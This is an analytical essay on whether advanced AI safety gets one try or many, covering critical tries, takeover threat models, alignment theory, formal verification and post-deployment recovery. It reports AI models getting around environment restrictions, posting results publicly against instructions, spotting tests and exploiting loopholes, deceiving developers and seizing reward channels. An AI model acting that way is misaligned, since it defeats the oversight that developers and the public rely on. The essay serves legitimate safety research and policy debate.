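# Safety before release or recovery after it: how one-try and many-try views of AI risk divide research and policy effort

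## The two views and the work each one calls for

People who work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm disagree about how many chances humanity will get to make the most powerful systems safe. On the one-try view, there is a point past which an alignment failure, in which a system pursues goals nobody intended, becomes permanent, so the first attempt past that point must succeed. The many-try view holds that most AI failures will be limited and recoverable, and that people can make AI safer by learning from them. Which view someone holds affects where they would put money and political effort.

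A laboratory that has just trained a new model and has a fixed safety budget can spend the money before release, on tests for dangerous abilities and on theory that might explain the model's behavior. Or it can let a few users in early and spend on monitoring, ways to cut off access quickly, and investigating failures afterwards. It can do some of both, but a researcher who spends six months on a proof is not building a monitoring system during that time. The right split depends on whether anyone will still be able to fix what the tests missed.

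OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave its own staff limited, monitored access to the model, which got around restrictions on its working environment in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity.

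This is OpenAI's own account, and the company takes it as support for learning through use. Someone on the one-try side would notice that the tests before use failed and that recovery worked because the damage was small. Even then, recovery was incomplete. In one episode, the model posted a research result on a public site against instructions. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but outsiders had already seen the idea and used it.

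### Alignment, deployment and recovery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions count (the developer's, the user's or society's) depends on the context. The definition covers what a system tends to do, not what it is able to do, so a badly aligned system can be harmless if it is weak enough.

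Deployment means putting a system into operational use. The word usually refers to a public launch, but a company also deploys a model when it has its own staff use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment and shows how far it can differ from a launch. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a system change experimental code or start training runs, which they would never let a customer's chatbot do. Outsiders see little of this. The law also covers internal deployment unevenly. On Kwon and Casper's reading, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, expressly addresses internal use but doesn't define key terms that trigger its requirements, while the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced the same month, would enforce its rules only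 when a company releases a system externally.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that companies will use the world's most advanced AI systems in-house first. If so, the first dangerous use could come months before any launch, and a check at release would be too late. On the one-try view, pre-deployment assurance therefore has to establish a system's safety before anyone uses it, inside the company or outside. One product of this work is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

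Post-deployment resilience is the ability to notice, limit, reverse and learn from failures once a system is in use. Part of it depends on the laboratory, which can carry out a rollback by withdrawing a model or a permission and returning to an earlier, safer state. Another part is societal resilience, the ability of institutions, infrastructure and the public to withstand harm and recover from it.

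These two parts can fail separately. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who can get them from measures that reduce the harm once those capabilities have spread. Rollback is the first kind, even though it happens after release, and it works only while the company still controls the model. Nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are already on other people's computers. Meta's Llama leaked online one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. From then on, any harm would have to be limited by other means, such as better defences against fraud or backup power for hospitals.

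The two views disagree about the irrecoverable share, which is the fraction of failures that nobody can undo. It is close to one on the one-try view, at least for failures of systems past the dangerous point, and close to zero on the many-try view. Even a small share creates a substantial risk over many failures. If one failure in a hundred is irrecoverable and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty failures is irrecoverable is about 40 per cent.

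### What makes a try critical

A critical try is an attempt whose failure would permanently end humanity's ability to correct the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the idea starkly in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties this danger to the first point at which AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" over humanity, roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. Until then, people are safe because the systems cannot take over, whatever their inclinations, but afterwards safety depends on the systems being aligned well enough that they do not choose to.

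Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

- Unilateral: a single AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- Coordination: a set of AI agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate in that way.
- Short-term correlation: humans would lose power if a set of agents all seized it within a relatively short period, even with no coordination among them.
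- Long-term correlation: humans would lose power if a set of agents did the same over a relatively long period, again without coordinating.

Most discussions are about the unilateral form. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent it from arising by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single system. But the most likely way of doing this leads towards the coordination form. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent system to guard it, and the guard and the hacker together may be able to do what the hacker could not do alone. They would still need a way to coordinate, which people might be able to block. People might also rely on tools that are not agents, or on technology whose properties humans can verify.

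Cutting off communication between AI systems does not prevent uncoordinated seizures of power. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of one system trying to seize power could give many systems a reason to act at the same time. Carlsmith therefore rates short-term correlation as harder to avoid than coordination. Long-term correlation is easier to avoid than short-term correlation, because people who have six months between one escape and the next may regain full control before the second begins.

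People may cross any of these thresholds without knowing it. Carlsmith notes that they won't necessarily know when a critical try is under way. Carlsmith also notes that an attempted takeover succeeds with some probability, so there may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, rather than a single system that first gains the advantage. Surviving one critical try also doesn't rule out another with a stronger system. This complicates any policy that puts its strictest controls just before the threshold, because someone has to decide where the threshold is.

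Carlsmith also argues that a "critical try" is less alarming than it sounds. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. By definition, nobody can learn from failing to avoid an existential catastrophe, but that is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. A difficult first attempt can also go well. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough from similar work with lower stakes.

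"You must succeed the first time" and "you cannot learn beforehand" are different claims, and the safety budget depends heavily on the second. If only the first is true, tests on weaker systems, and even failures in ordinary use, are practice for the critical try, so a laboratory that expects just one such try still has good reason to pay for monitoring now. If both are true, much of that practice is of little use. The second claim needs its own reasons, and one that Carlsmith singles out is that AI systems might actively work against efforts to learn about their motives while the stakes are still low.

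Some losses may also be irreversible without any takeover. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay proposed that a try is critical whenever it starts a process that people cannot or will not stop, and that has a significant chance of going badly and greatly raising the odds of doom. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar process, in which institutions hand one decision after another to AI because each handover looks efficient, until humans can no longer oversee the result. Neither view fits this case well, because it is hard to identify a first try, and people could have reversed any single step but may not be able to reverse all of them together.

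### The two portfolios

Someone who accepts both of Carlsmith's claims will want the hard thinking finished before the dangerous system exists, and will want everyone to wait until it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments agree to hold off on AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely. Its authors believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. They add that a halt would also help against misuse and mass unemployment, so people who doubt the alignment argument might still support one.

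On the many-try side, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats the current system as a way to learn how to make the next one safe. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, plays down the need for special measures even more, and sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

Each side also has a particular fear about the other's approach. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions, and says the company should take responsibility for proving them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* criticizes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most hands, as brittle because it depends entirely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences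 across society.

| | One-try view | Many-try view |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured research | Alignment theory, formal proof, safety cases, tests for dangerous abilities before any use | Monitoring, analysis of incidents, new tests based on real failures, rollback |
| Favoured policy | A pause or an international halt until developers can show that the next step is safe | Staged release, graduated autonomy (more freedom for a system only as its record justifies it), investment in societal resilience |
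| Favoured law | Ex ante rules, which apply before harm: licences and approval before training or use, internal use included | Ex post rules, which apply after harm: liability and reports on incidents |
| Greatest fear about the other side | It will go on learning from failures until one of them is final; its plan rests on assumptions nobody has proved (MIRI) | It will stake everything on one barrier and leave society unprepared when the barrier gives way (Knight First Amendment Institute) |

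Neither safety work before release nor preparation for recovery after it has strong evidence behind it yet. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. They also find little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI risks in particular.

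Many people hold views between these two. Someone can consistently put the share of irrecoverable failures near zero for a customer-service chatbot and much higher for a system that can run a research laboratory, and move money from recovery to assurance as models become more capable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the one-try view. Kraus sees no good reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system powerful enough that its failure could not be undone. He thinks step-by-step learning could keep working if there is no such break, but he still writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

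Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* also mixes the two views. It claims that even if people cannot solve alignment, they can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment, and it makes safeguards for doing so a top priority. This hope fits the many-try view because it assumes there will be time to correct a misaligned model. But the essay calls for developers to test those safeguards as well as build them, and for an early system of roughly human-level ability, much of that testing would have to happen before the system is in use.

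## The case that there is only one try

Testing safeguards before a system is in use, as Anthropic proposes, helps only if the tests resemble the use. People on the one-try side doubt that any safe test can resemble the situation they fear most. Their argument has four premises:

1. At some point developers will build an AI system, or a group of systems, able to kill or disempower humanity.
2. If such a system does so, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake.
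3. Tests on weaker systems do not reproduce the conditions that decide whether a system with that much power is safe.
4. Success therefore depends on what people understand before they build it.

Someone who accepts only that the danger is real and the failure permanent has reason to be very careful, but can still practice on weaker systems. If the claim about tests is also true, and weak systems' failures are a poor guide to those of strong ones, people can't rely on that practice. They need a theory of how the systems work that is good enough to predict behavior in conditions nobody has observed.

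In his 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a dangerous system smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. He grants that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems first. He thinks people would work out which ideas were good within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. But he also thinks their time is limited, because he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first gaining that ability. He would count it as a success if a system carried out one enormous useful task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

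Yudkowsky argues that developers can't rely on tests because they can't let a lethally dangerous system act, see whether it kills anyone, and correct it afterwards. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behavior carries over to situations where they aren't. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, or return after a patch has suppressed them. For example, a system may behave well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of alignment problems would first appear after this kind of deception had begun, but nobody has measured this. Developers could try to provoke these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones and find solutions that still worked on stronger systems.

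Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, adds two obstacles that come sooner. Research that helps people direct an AI system also tends to help them make it more powerful, and he guesses that the gains in power come first. Regulators would struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones, since every AI laboratory would have a reassuring claim and nobody would have a theory to judge it by. Even if people overcame both obstacles, they would still have to trust a new theory of artificial minds the first time it mattered. Soares calls worrying about that "something of a luxury" for now, because no theory comes close to predicting even the laboratory data.

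### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "Before" and "After" to mean the periods before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers have to align a system Before, and the alignment has to hold After.

Suppose someone is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country, and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave perfectly, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or deny him the job, and he can't yet order the army to intimidate parliament.

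How much the town learns from the trial depends on how often an untrustworthy Bob would pass it. Suppose Bob is as likely to be trustworthy as not, and a trustworthy Bob always passes. If an untrustworthy Bob would pass one time in ten, a pass raises the chance that he is trustworthy to about 91 per cent. If he would pass nine times in ten, because he knows what the town is looking for, a pass raises it only to about 53 per cent. Repeating the trial may not help much, since a Bob who sees through one trial will probably see through the next.

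Developers could test an AI system by tricking it into believing it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to fall for the trick is not the system that matters, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. A theory of cognition might show that the fake opportunity puts the system in the same state as a real one would. The test would then be only as reliable as the theory, which would also have to cover any smarter successors the system creates.

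A theory can have an excellent record and still fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made correct predictions in a thousand areas, yet it would misdirect a payload travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator forbidding an interstellar delivery because of that error alone. The regulator would be right, though the scientists would feel cheated. Soares's earlier version of the example also suggests a way to lower the risk. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit, so people who have to trust an untested theory should rely on it for as little as they can.

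Neither author thinks success on a first attempt is impossible. They say that space-probe engineers sometimes manage it with robust tools and strong predictive theories, which AI developers lack. Theory-first researchers are trying to supply these, but the authors themselves conclude that developers should stop pushing AI forward.

### Two probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky worked through the comparison with engineering in a 4 May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The histories below follow his account.

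NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had built it to accept software updates by radio in case of such problems. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that might have fixed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

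Yudkowsky uses the Viking lander to argue that adding a repair mechanism does not turn a one-try problem into an ordinary one. The radio link let engineers fix some faults, but they could not physically reach the lander, so they could not fix a fault in the link itself. A laboratory that relies on rollback has the same weakness if a failure or a model can disable the rollback mechanism.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, test chambers on Earth and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it couldn't reproduce eleven months in space on the ground. Yudkowsky accepts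 that this knowledge helped, and that the probe might have failed much sooner without it, but he argues that it wasn't enough.

The failure of the Maginot Line left France no chance to try again. France began building these border forts in 1929, drawing on the lessons of the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give France time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly, and France fell.

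Yudkowsky also uses the war to answer the claim that developers will get many small tries. He imagines a French official arguing that France has many tries at fighting Germany, because there will be many clashes and no single soldier's death will lose the war. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but an ordinary start-up that runs out of money is finished. The official also says that France can learn during the invasion, since battalions will cross the border one after another. Yudkowsky answers that France could not rebuild the line between battalions.

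The charge is fair against anyone who reasons that a failure of superintelligence would be recoverable because chatbot failures are. It does not apply to people who claim that small failures can teach developers how to avoid the large one.

### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from that second point to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot this way. They already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and they have standards they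 can't yet meet for understanding the inside of AI systems.

Christiano also disputes the size of the jump. Yudkowsky describes the move from lower to higher intelligence as a drastic shift, while Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to work across the whole gap at once. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them study the problems that deception would have hidden, and they lose anyway if they can't solve it. He expects some help from AI as well, because systems able to double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up alignment research.

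Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has less effect on the scientific one. Even if laboratories can learn from weak systems, they might not do so.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay does not name Christiano, but Oliver Habryka quoted the objection in the comments as an example of what the essay answers. In the essay, Yudkowsky denies ever having said that people should get everything right from pure theory. Another reader illustrated the reply with a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the painter that sales bring in money does not answer the question, because they may not bring in enough.

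*AGI Ruin* supports Yudkowsky's account of what he had claimed, since it says explicitly that developers can gather information beforehand. But it spends far more space on reasons why that information won't carry over, so Christiano exaggerated a real tendency in the essay.

The remaining disagreement is about how far work with weaker AI systems can change the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism Habryka had also quoted, restated his view in the comments on *Irretrievability*. He thinks there is some chance of such a catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker systems can substantially change it, depending on the time available, how well people use that time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks said the essay did not change his estimate. Neither *Irretrievability* nor Christiano's list, which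 Christiano describes as mostly "stated without argument", gives a measure of how much learning carries over from one AI system to the next.

### How far probes and wars resemble AI

In another comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project treats "first" as a matter of degree. Putting a rocket into orbit when no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending astronauts to the space station in a capsule design that has already made the trip ten times is hardly one at all. He places the critical moment for AI much closer to the rocket case than the capsule case, partly because an AI system may recognize a test and behave differently in it. A dummy with the mass of an astronaut works well enough in a spacecraft test because the capsule does not respond to whether the passenger is real.

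Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with probes is, if anything, too favorable to AI developers, because NASA understood space far better than developers understand their models. But a laboratory can run a model millions of times before relying on it, whereas NASA could fly the Mars Observer only once. He also chose his cases because they failed, so they don't show how often first attempts go wrong. Even Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years.

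Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, roughly estimated that half of cubesats, very small satellites built from standard parts, never made contact after launch or failed within days until about 2009. The rate later fell to about 20 per cent. Wagner credits most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies and to suppliers whose parts had flown before, so new teams benefited from earlier attempts by others. AI developers reuse methods in much the same way, which supports Christiano's view. It is unclear whether a jump in capability would change the conditions so much that a method's earlier record is no longer evidence that it will work.

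A reader of Soares's essay made a similar case with the Wright brothers, who flew gliders, found that much of the existing data was wrong, collected their own, and worked out how to control an aircraft once their gliders were good enough. But a glider crash left everyone else free to try again. Gradual progress also does not always make the next step safer. Another commenter pointed out that if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth does not reveal whether the full-sized bomb will. Anyone relying on gradual progress has to explain how the earlier steps reduce the risk of the later ones.

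In one respect, war is a closer analogy to AI than a Mars mission is, because an enemy looks for weak points. But Germany also had one try in 1940, and it won. Between equal opponents the odds are about even, so the argument depends on the AI being much stronger. Several readers also corrected the history, saying that French planners meant the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where their field army would meet it. The line did this, but the army lost. That weakens the lesson about misleading experience, though France still lost the war by losing that battle. France's allies freed it four years later, so its defeat was less final than the one Yudkowsky fears.

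Kokotajlo thinks humanity would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the only problems were the try itself and the usual optimism of people running projects. He expects more than one such try, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of failing at least one is about 56 per cent. Allowing for poor understanding, secrecy and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies keep racing. His overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on rules. He says he has no good way to calculate these numbers.

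He also thinks people can make a dangerous step less of a first try by running massive, realistic tests and keeping the system from recognizing them as tests. Layers of monitoring and redundancy would make the step less critical, because a failure would be less likely to end in catastrophe.

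## Research built for a single try: theory and proof

Kokotajlo's measures still depend on tests and barriers that a capable system might get around. Researchers who accept the whole one-try argument want to understand the system in a way that holds in conditions nobody has tested. MIRI looked for a mathematical account of what a reliable agent is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for explanations of particular trained networks. Guaranteed safe AI, a newer proposal, is to check a network's behavior against a model of the world without explaining the network itself.

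### MIRI's agent foundations

Researchers once used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this design in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to argue that extensive testing is not enough for a system smarter than its designers. They argue that people also need to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it.

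Nobody could study the second question before such systems existed, so MIRI worked on the first. It wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, but without Shannon's description it would be hard to justify confidence in the shortcuts that practical programs use.

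In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal agent that receives one bit at a time and predicts the next. It treats every computer program as a possible environment, discards those whose output does not match the bits so far, and gives shorter programs more weight (in the standard version, each extra bit of length halves the weight). Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that both versions place the agent outside its environment, but a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world. Nobody could say which possible worlds such an agent should consider or how to weight them. Hutter's agent is also scored on the rewards it observes, so the highest-scoring agents would probably seize control of the channel that delivers those rewards. Punishing attempts to do this would only encourage an agent to hide its intentions until it could succeed.

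Scoring the state of the world instead of the observed reward creates another problem. Suppose designers want an agent to make diamond, which they define by its atomic structure. If the agent comes to model the world with quantum physics, someone has to specify which patterns in that model count as atoms. MIRI also worked on decision theory (how an ideal agent should choose), logical uncertainty (how to judge mathematical claims without time to prove them), and how an agent can reason reliably about one more intelligent than itself.

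Some sympathetic critics doubted the strategy from early on. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a debate in which Jacob Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky wanted theorem proving in place of statistical tests. Yudkowsky replied that he trusts a statistical guarantee when its assumptions hold. If 1,000 draws from a barrel all succeed, the next draw from the same barrel will very probably succeed. But he argued that this kind of guarantee does not cover one real-world run after 10,000 simulations, because that run is not a draw from the same barrel.

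Luke Muehlhauser, then also at MIRI, compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add redundant parts. Steinhardt answered that space is an unusually simple environment. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that developers had to design every component with safety in mind. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He would accept a well-understood vision system inside a safe design, but he was much more pessimistic about adding a safe design to an existing powerful system.

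Developers went on to build systems in roughly the order he feared. Soares complains in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that modern AI engineering consists of training enormous networks, and that few of the people doing it are trying to understand minds. MIRI adjusted, announcing in *New paper* (2016) that about half of its research team's time would go to aligning machine-learning systems. It also promised a breakthrough in logical uncertainty. This was logical induction, a method that gives sensible probabilities to unproved statements but is far too slow to use in practice. MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in that as well.

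MIRI named public communication and policy as its new priority in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had become more pessimistic about people solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to a long halt. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the change had eliminated the agent foundations team. MIRI's stated reason was a shortage of time, not that the problems were unsolvable. Still, about a decade of work had not produced a theory that anyone could apply to a frontier model.

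### Worst cases and explanations

Christiano expects researchers to learn a good deal from weak systems, yet ARC's early method used few experiments. One researcher proposed a way to train an AI system, and another tried to describe a plausible system that would result from that training and still do something terrible. If the second succeeded, the first had to repair or drop the proposal.

ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge considers a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The owners want the system to report whether the diamond is still there, even when the camera image is misleading. If they train it on questions they can answer themselves, a system that reports the facts will give the same answers in training as one that reports what a person watching the camera would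 believe. The two systems' answers differ only when the image is misleading, which is the case where the owners need the system's report.

This method suits a critical try because researchers look for the failure on paper before it can harm anyone. It is also very demanding, because one counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, even if nobody would ever build the system in the counterexample. The search may therefore end with no acceptable method.

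ARC later turned to explaining trained networks. If researchers could explain well enough why the vault system normally predicts a diamond on camera, they could flag when it predicted one for a different reason, such as the picture in front of the lens. A full mathematical proof about a large network is probably infeasible, so ARC has studied looser arguments. In a 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked how to formalise estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

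Suppose, for example, that a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either plus one or minus one. Without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for a total error of 100, in case they all have the same sign. If the signs are independent and random, the total will typically be about 10. This estimate is far more useful, but it is wrong if something makes the errors line up. On the one-try view, the main worry is a hidden connection that appears only in rare conditions, so such an estimate gives weaker protection than a proof.

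### A real proof about a very small network

ARC also funded an attempt to prove facts about a trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, but these had only one layer and one attention head. On average, they were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The team aimed to prove a minimum accuracy for a given model over all 16.8 million possible lists.

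Running the model on every list gives the exact answer, but the computation required grows rapidly with size. Adding a fifth number to the list would multiply it by roughly 80. So the team used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number.

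Knowledge of the model's structure shortens the proof. Gross and colleagues showed, for example, that the model must get the list 5, 20, 63, 12 right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These simpler lists keep the maximum (63) and the final number (12) and fill the other places using at most one further number from the original, as in 5, 5, 63, 12. There are far fewer of the simpler lists, and each one covers many originals.

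| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of how the model works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation that the first does, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs a sixteenth as much computation as the second but guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy, although the model's actual accuracy is unchanged. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

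Gross and colleagues trace much of the loss to small errors of the kind in the sum above. Their account of the model leaves out many small effects that look like noise, and since they don't know how these combine, a proof has to assume the worst combination. One simplification was very accurate when they applied it to the product of several matrices, but when they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst case, the possible error grew by orders of magnitude and the guarantee became useless. They suggest that ARC's looser arguments might help.

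This was about as easy a case as a trained transformer can offer. The number of inputs was finite and "largest number" has an exact definition, yet the team could not find a proof that was both short and tight. The 95.3 per cent guarantee cannot rule out a mistake on about 790,000 lists, which is fine for a toy model but useless if one of those inputs could set off a catastrophe. Across the proofs, however, a more faithful account of the model gave a better guarantee. This supports the more modest hope of using the quality of the guarantee to score how well researchers understand a network.

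### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking an AI system's behavior without first explaining how it works internally. They think this may be easier than explaining the system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Their design has three parts, which can be illustrated with a driverless car.

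The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system acted in a given way. For the car, it would cover roads, weather, sensors, other vehicles and people. It has to include every effect that matters for safety and overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. Researchers can assign probabilities to some uncertainties, but nobody can supply a sensible number for others. For example, nobody can predict a pedestrian precisely, so the model can list a range of things the pedestrian might do, and the car must be safe for each of them. The car may have to drive very slowly to meet that requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from none at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or that someone has proved to follow from physics.

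The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The car's specification could be a ranked rulebook that puts avoiding a collision above staying in lane. The system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that, unlike with an open-ended reward, there is no pressure to keep seeking more. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because harm depends on facts about the listener's life and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler proxy may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a powerful system optimizes for it.

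The verifier then has to show that the car meets the specification in the world model. Ideally it produces a proof or, failing that, a reliable upper limit on the chance of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three grades as strong enough, which excludes ordinary tests and automated searches for failures. A proof may be very hard to find but still easy to check with a program of only a few hundred lines. People can then trust the checker without trusting whatever found the proof.

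Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can do. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But the example fits the one-try view poorly, because engineers could learn from those collapses while they developed the theory.

### Does the proof cover the world?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety makes the main objection to this approach, which is that a proof is about symbols and protects people only as far as the symbols match the world. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give some of the evidence for this. Even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems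 by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the hardware would behave as described.

The defenders first reply that a world model can include its own chance of being wrong. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most *ε*. If the plan is provably safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. For a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if *ε* is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if *ε* is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but there may be no good way to estimate *ε* for a situation that nobody has seen before.

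They also argue that an AI system would need an accurate world model to carry out a complicated takeover plan, so such models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one working plan could still miss others that a verifier would need to rule out. The attacker's model may also consist of weights that no person can audit.

The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where regulators and critics can dispute them. If nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee that a system is safe, then probably no other method can guarantee it either. This reply works against people who claim to have a better guarantee, but not against someone on the many-try side, who never promised one and would spend the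 money on limiting the damage. Dalrymple and colleagues' own design, though meant to give assurance in advance, also includes a way to recover. Monitors would watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup controller would bring the car to a safe stop.

### ARIA's change of direction

*Safeguarded AI*, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest effort described so far to put this idea into practice. It began as a £59 million programme to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI. Under the original plan, researchers would show that frontier AI could do valuable work inside a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through such gatekeepers.

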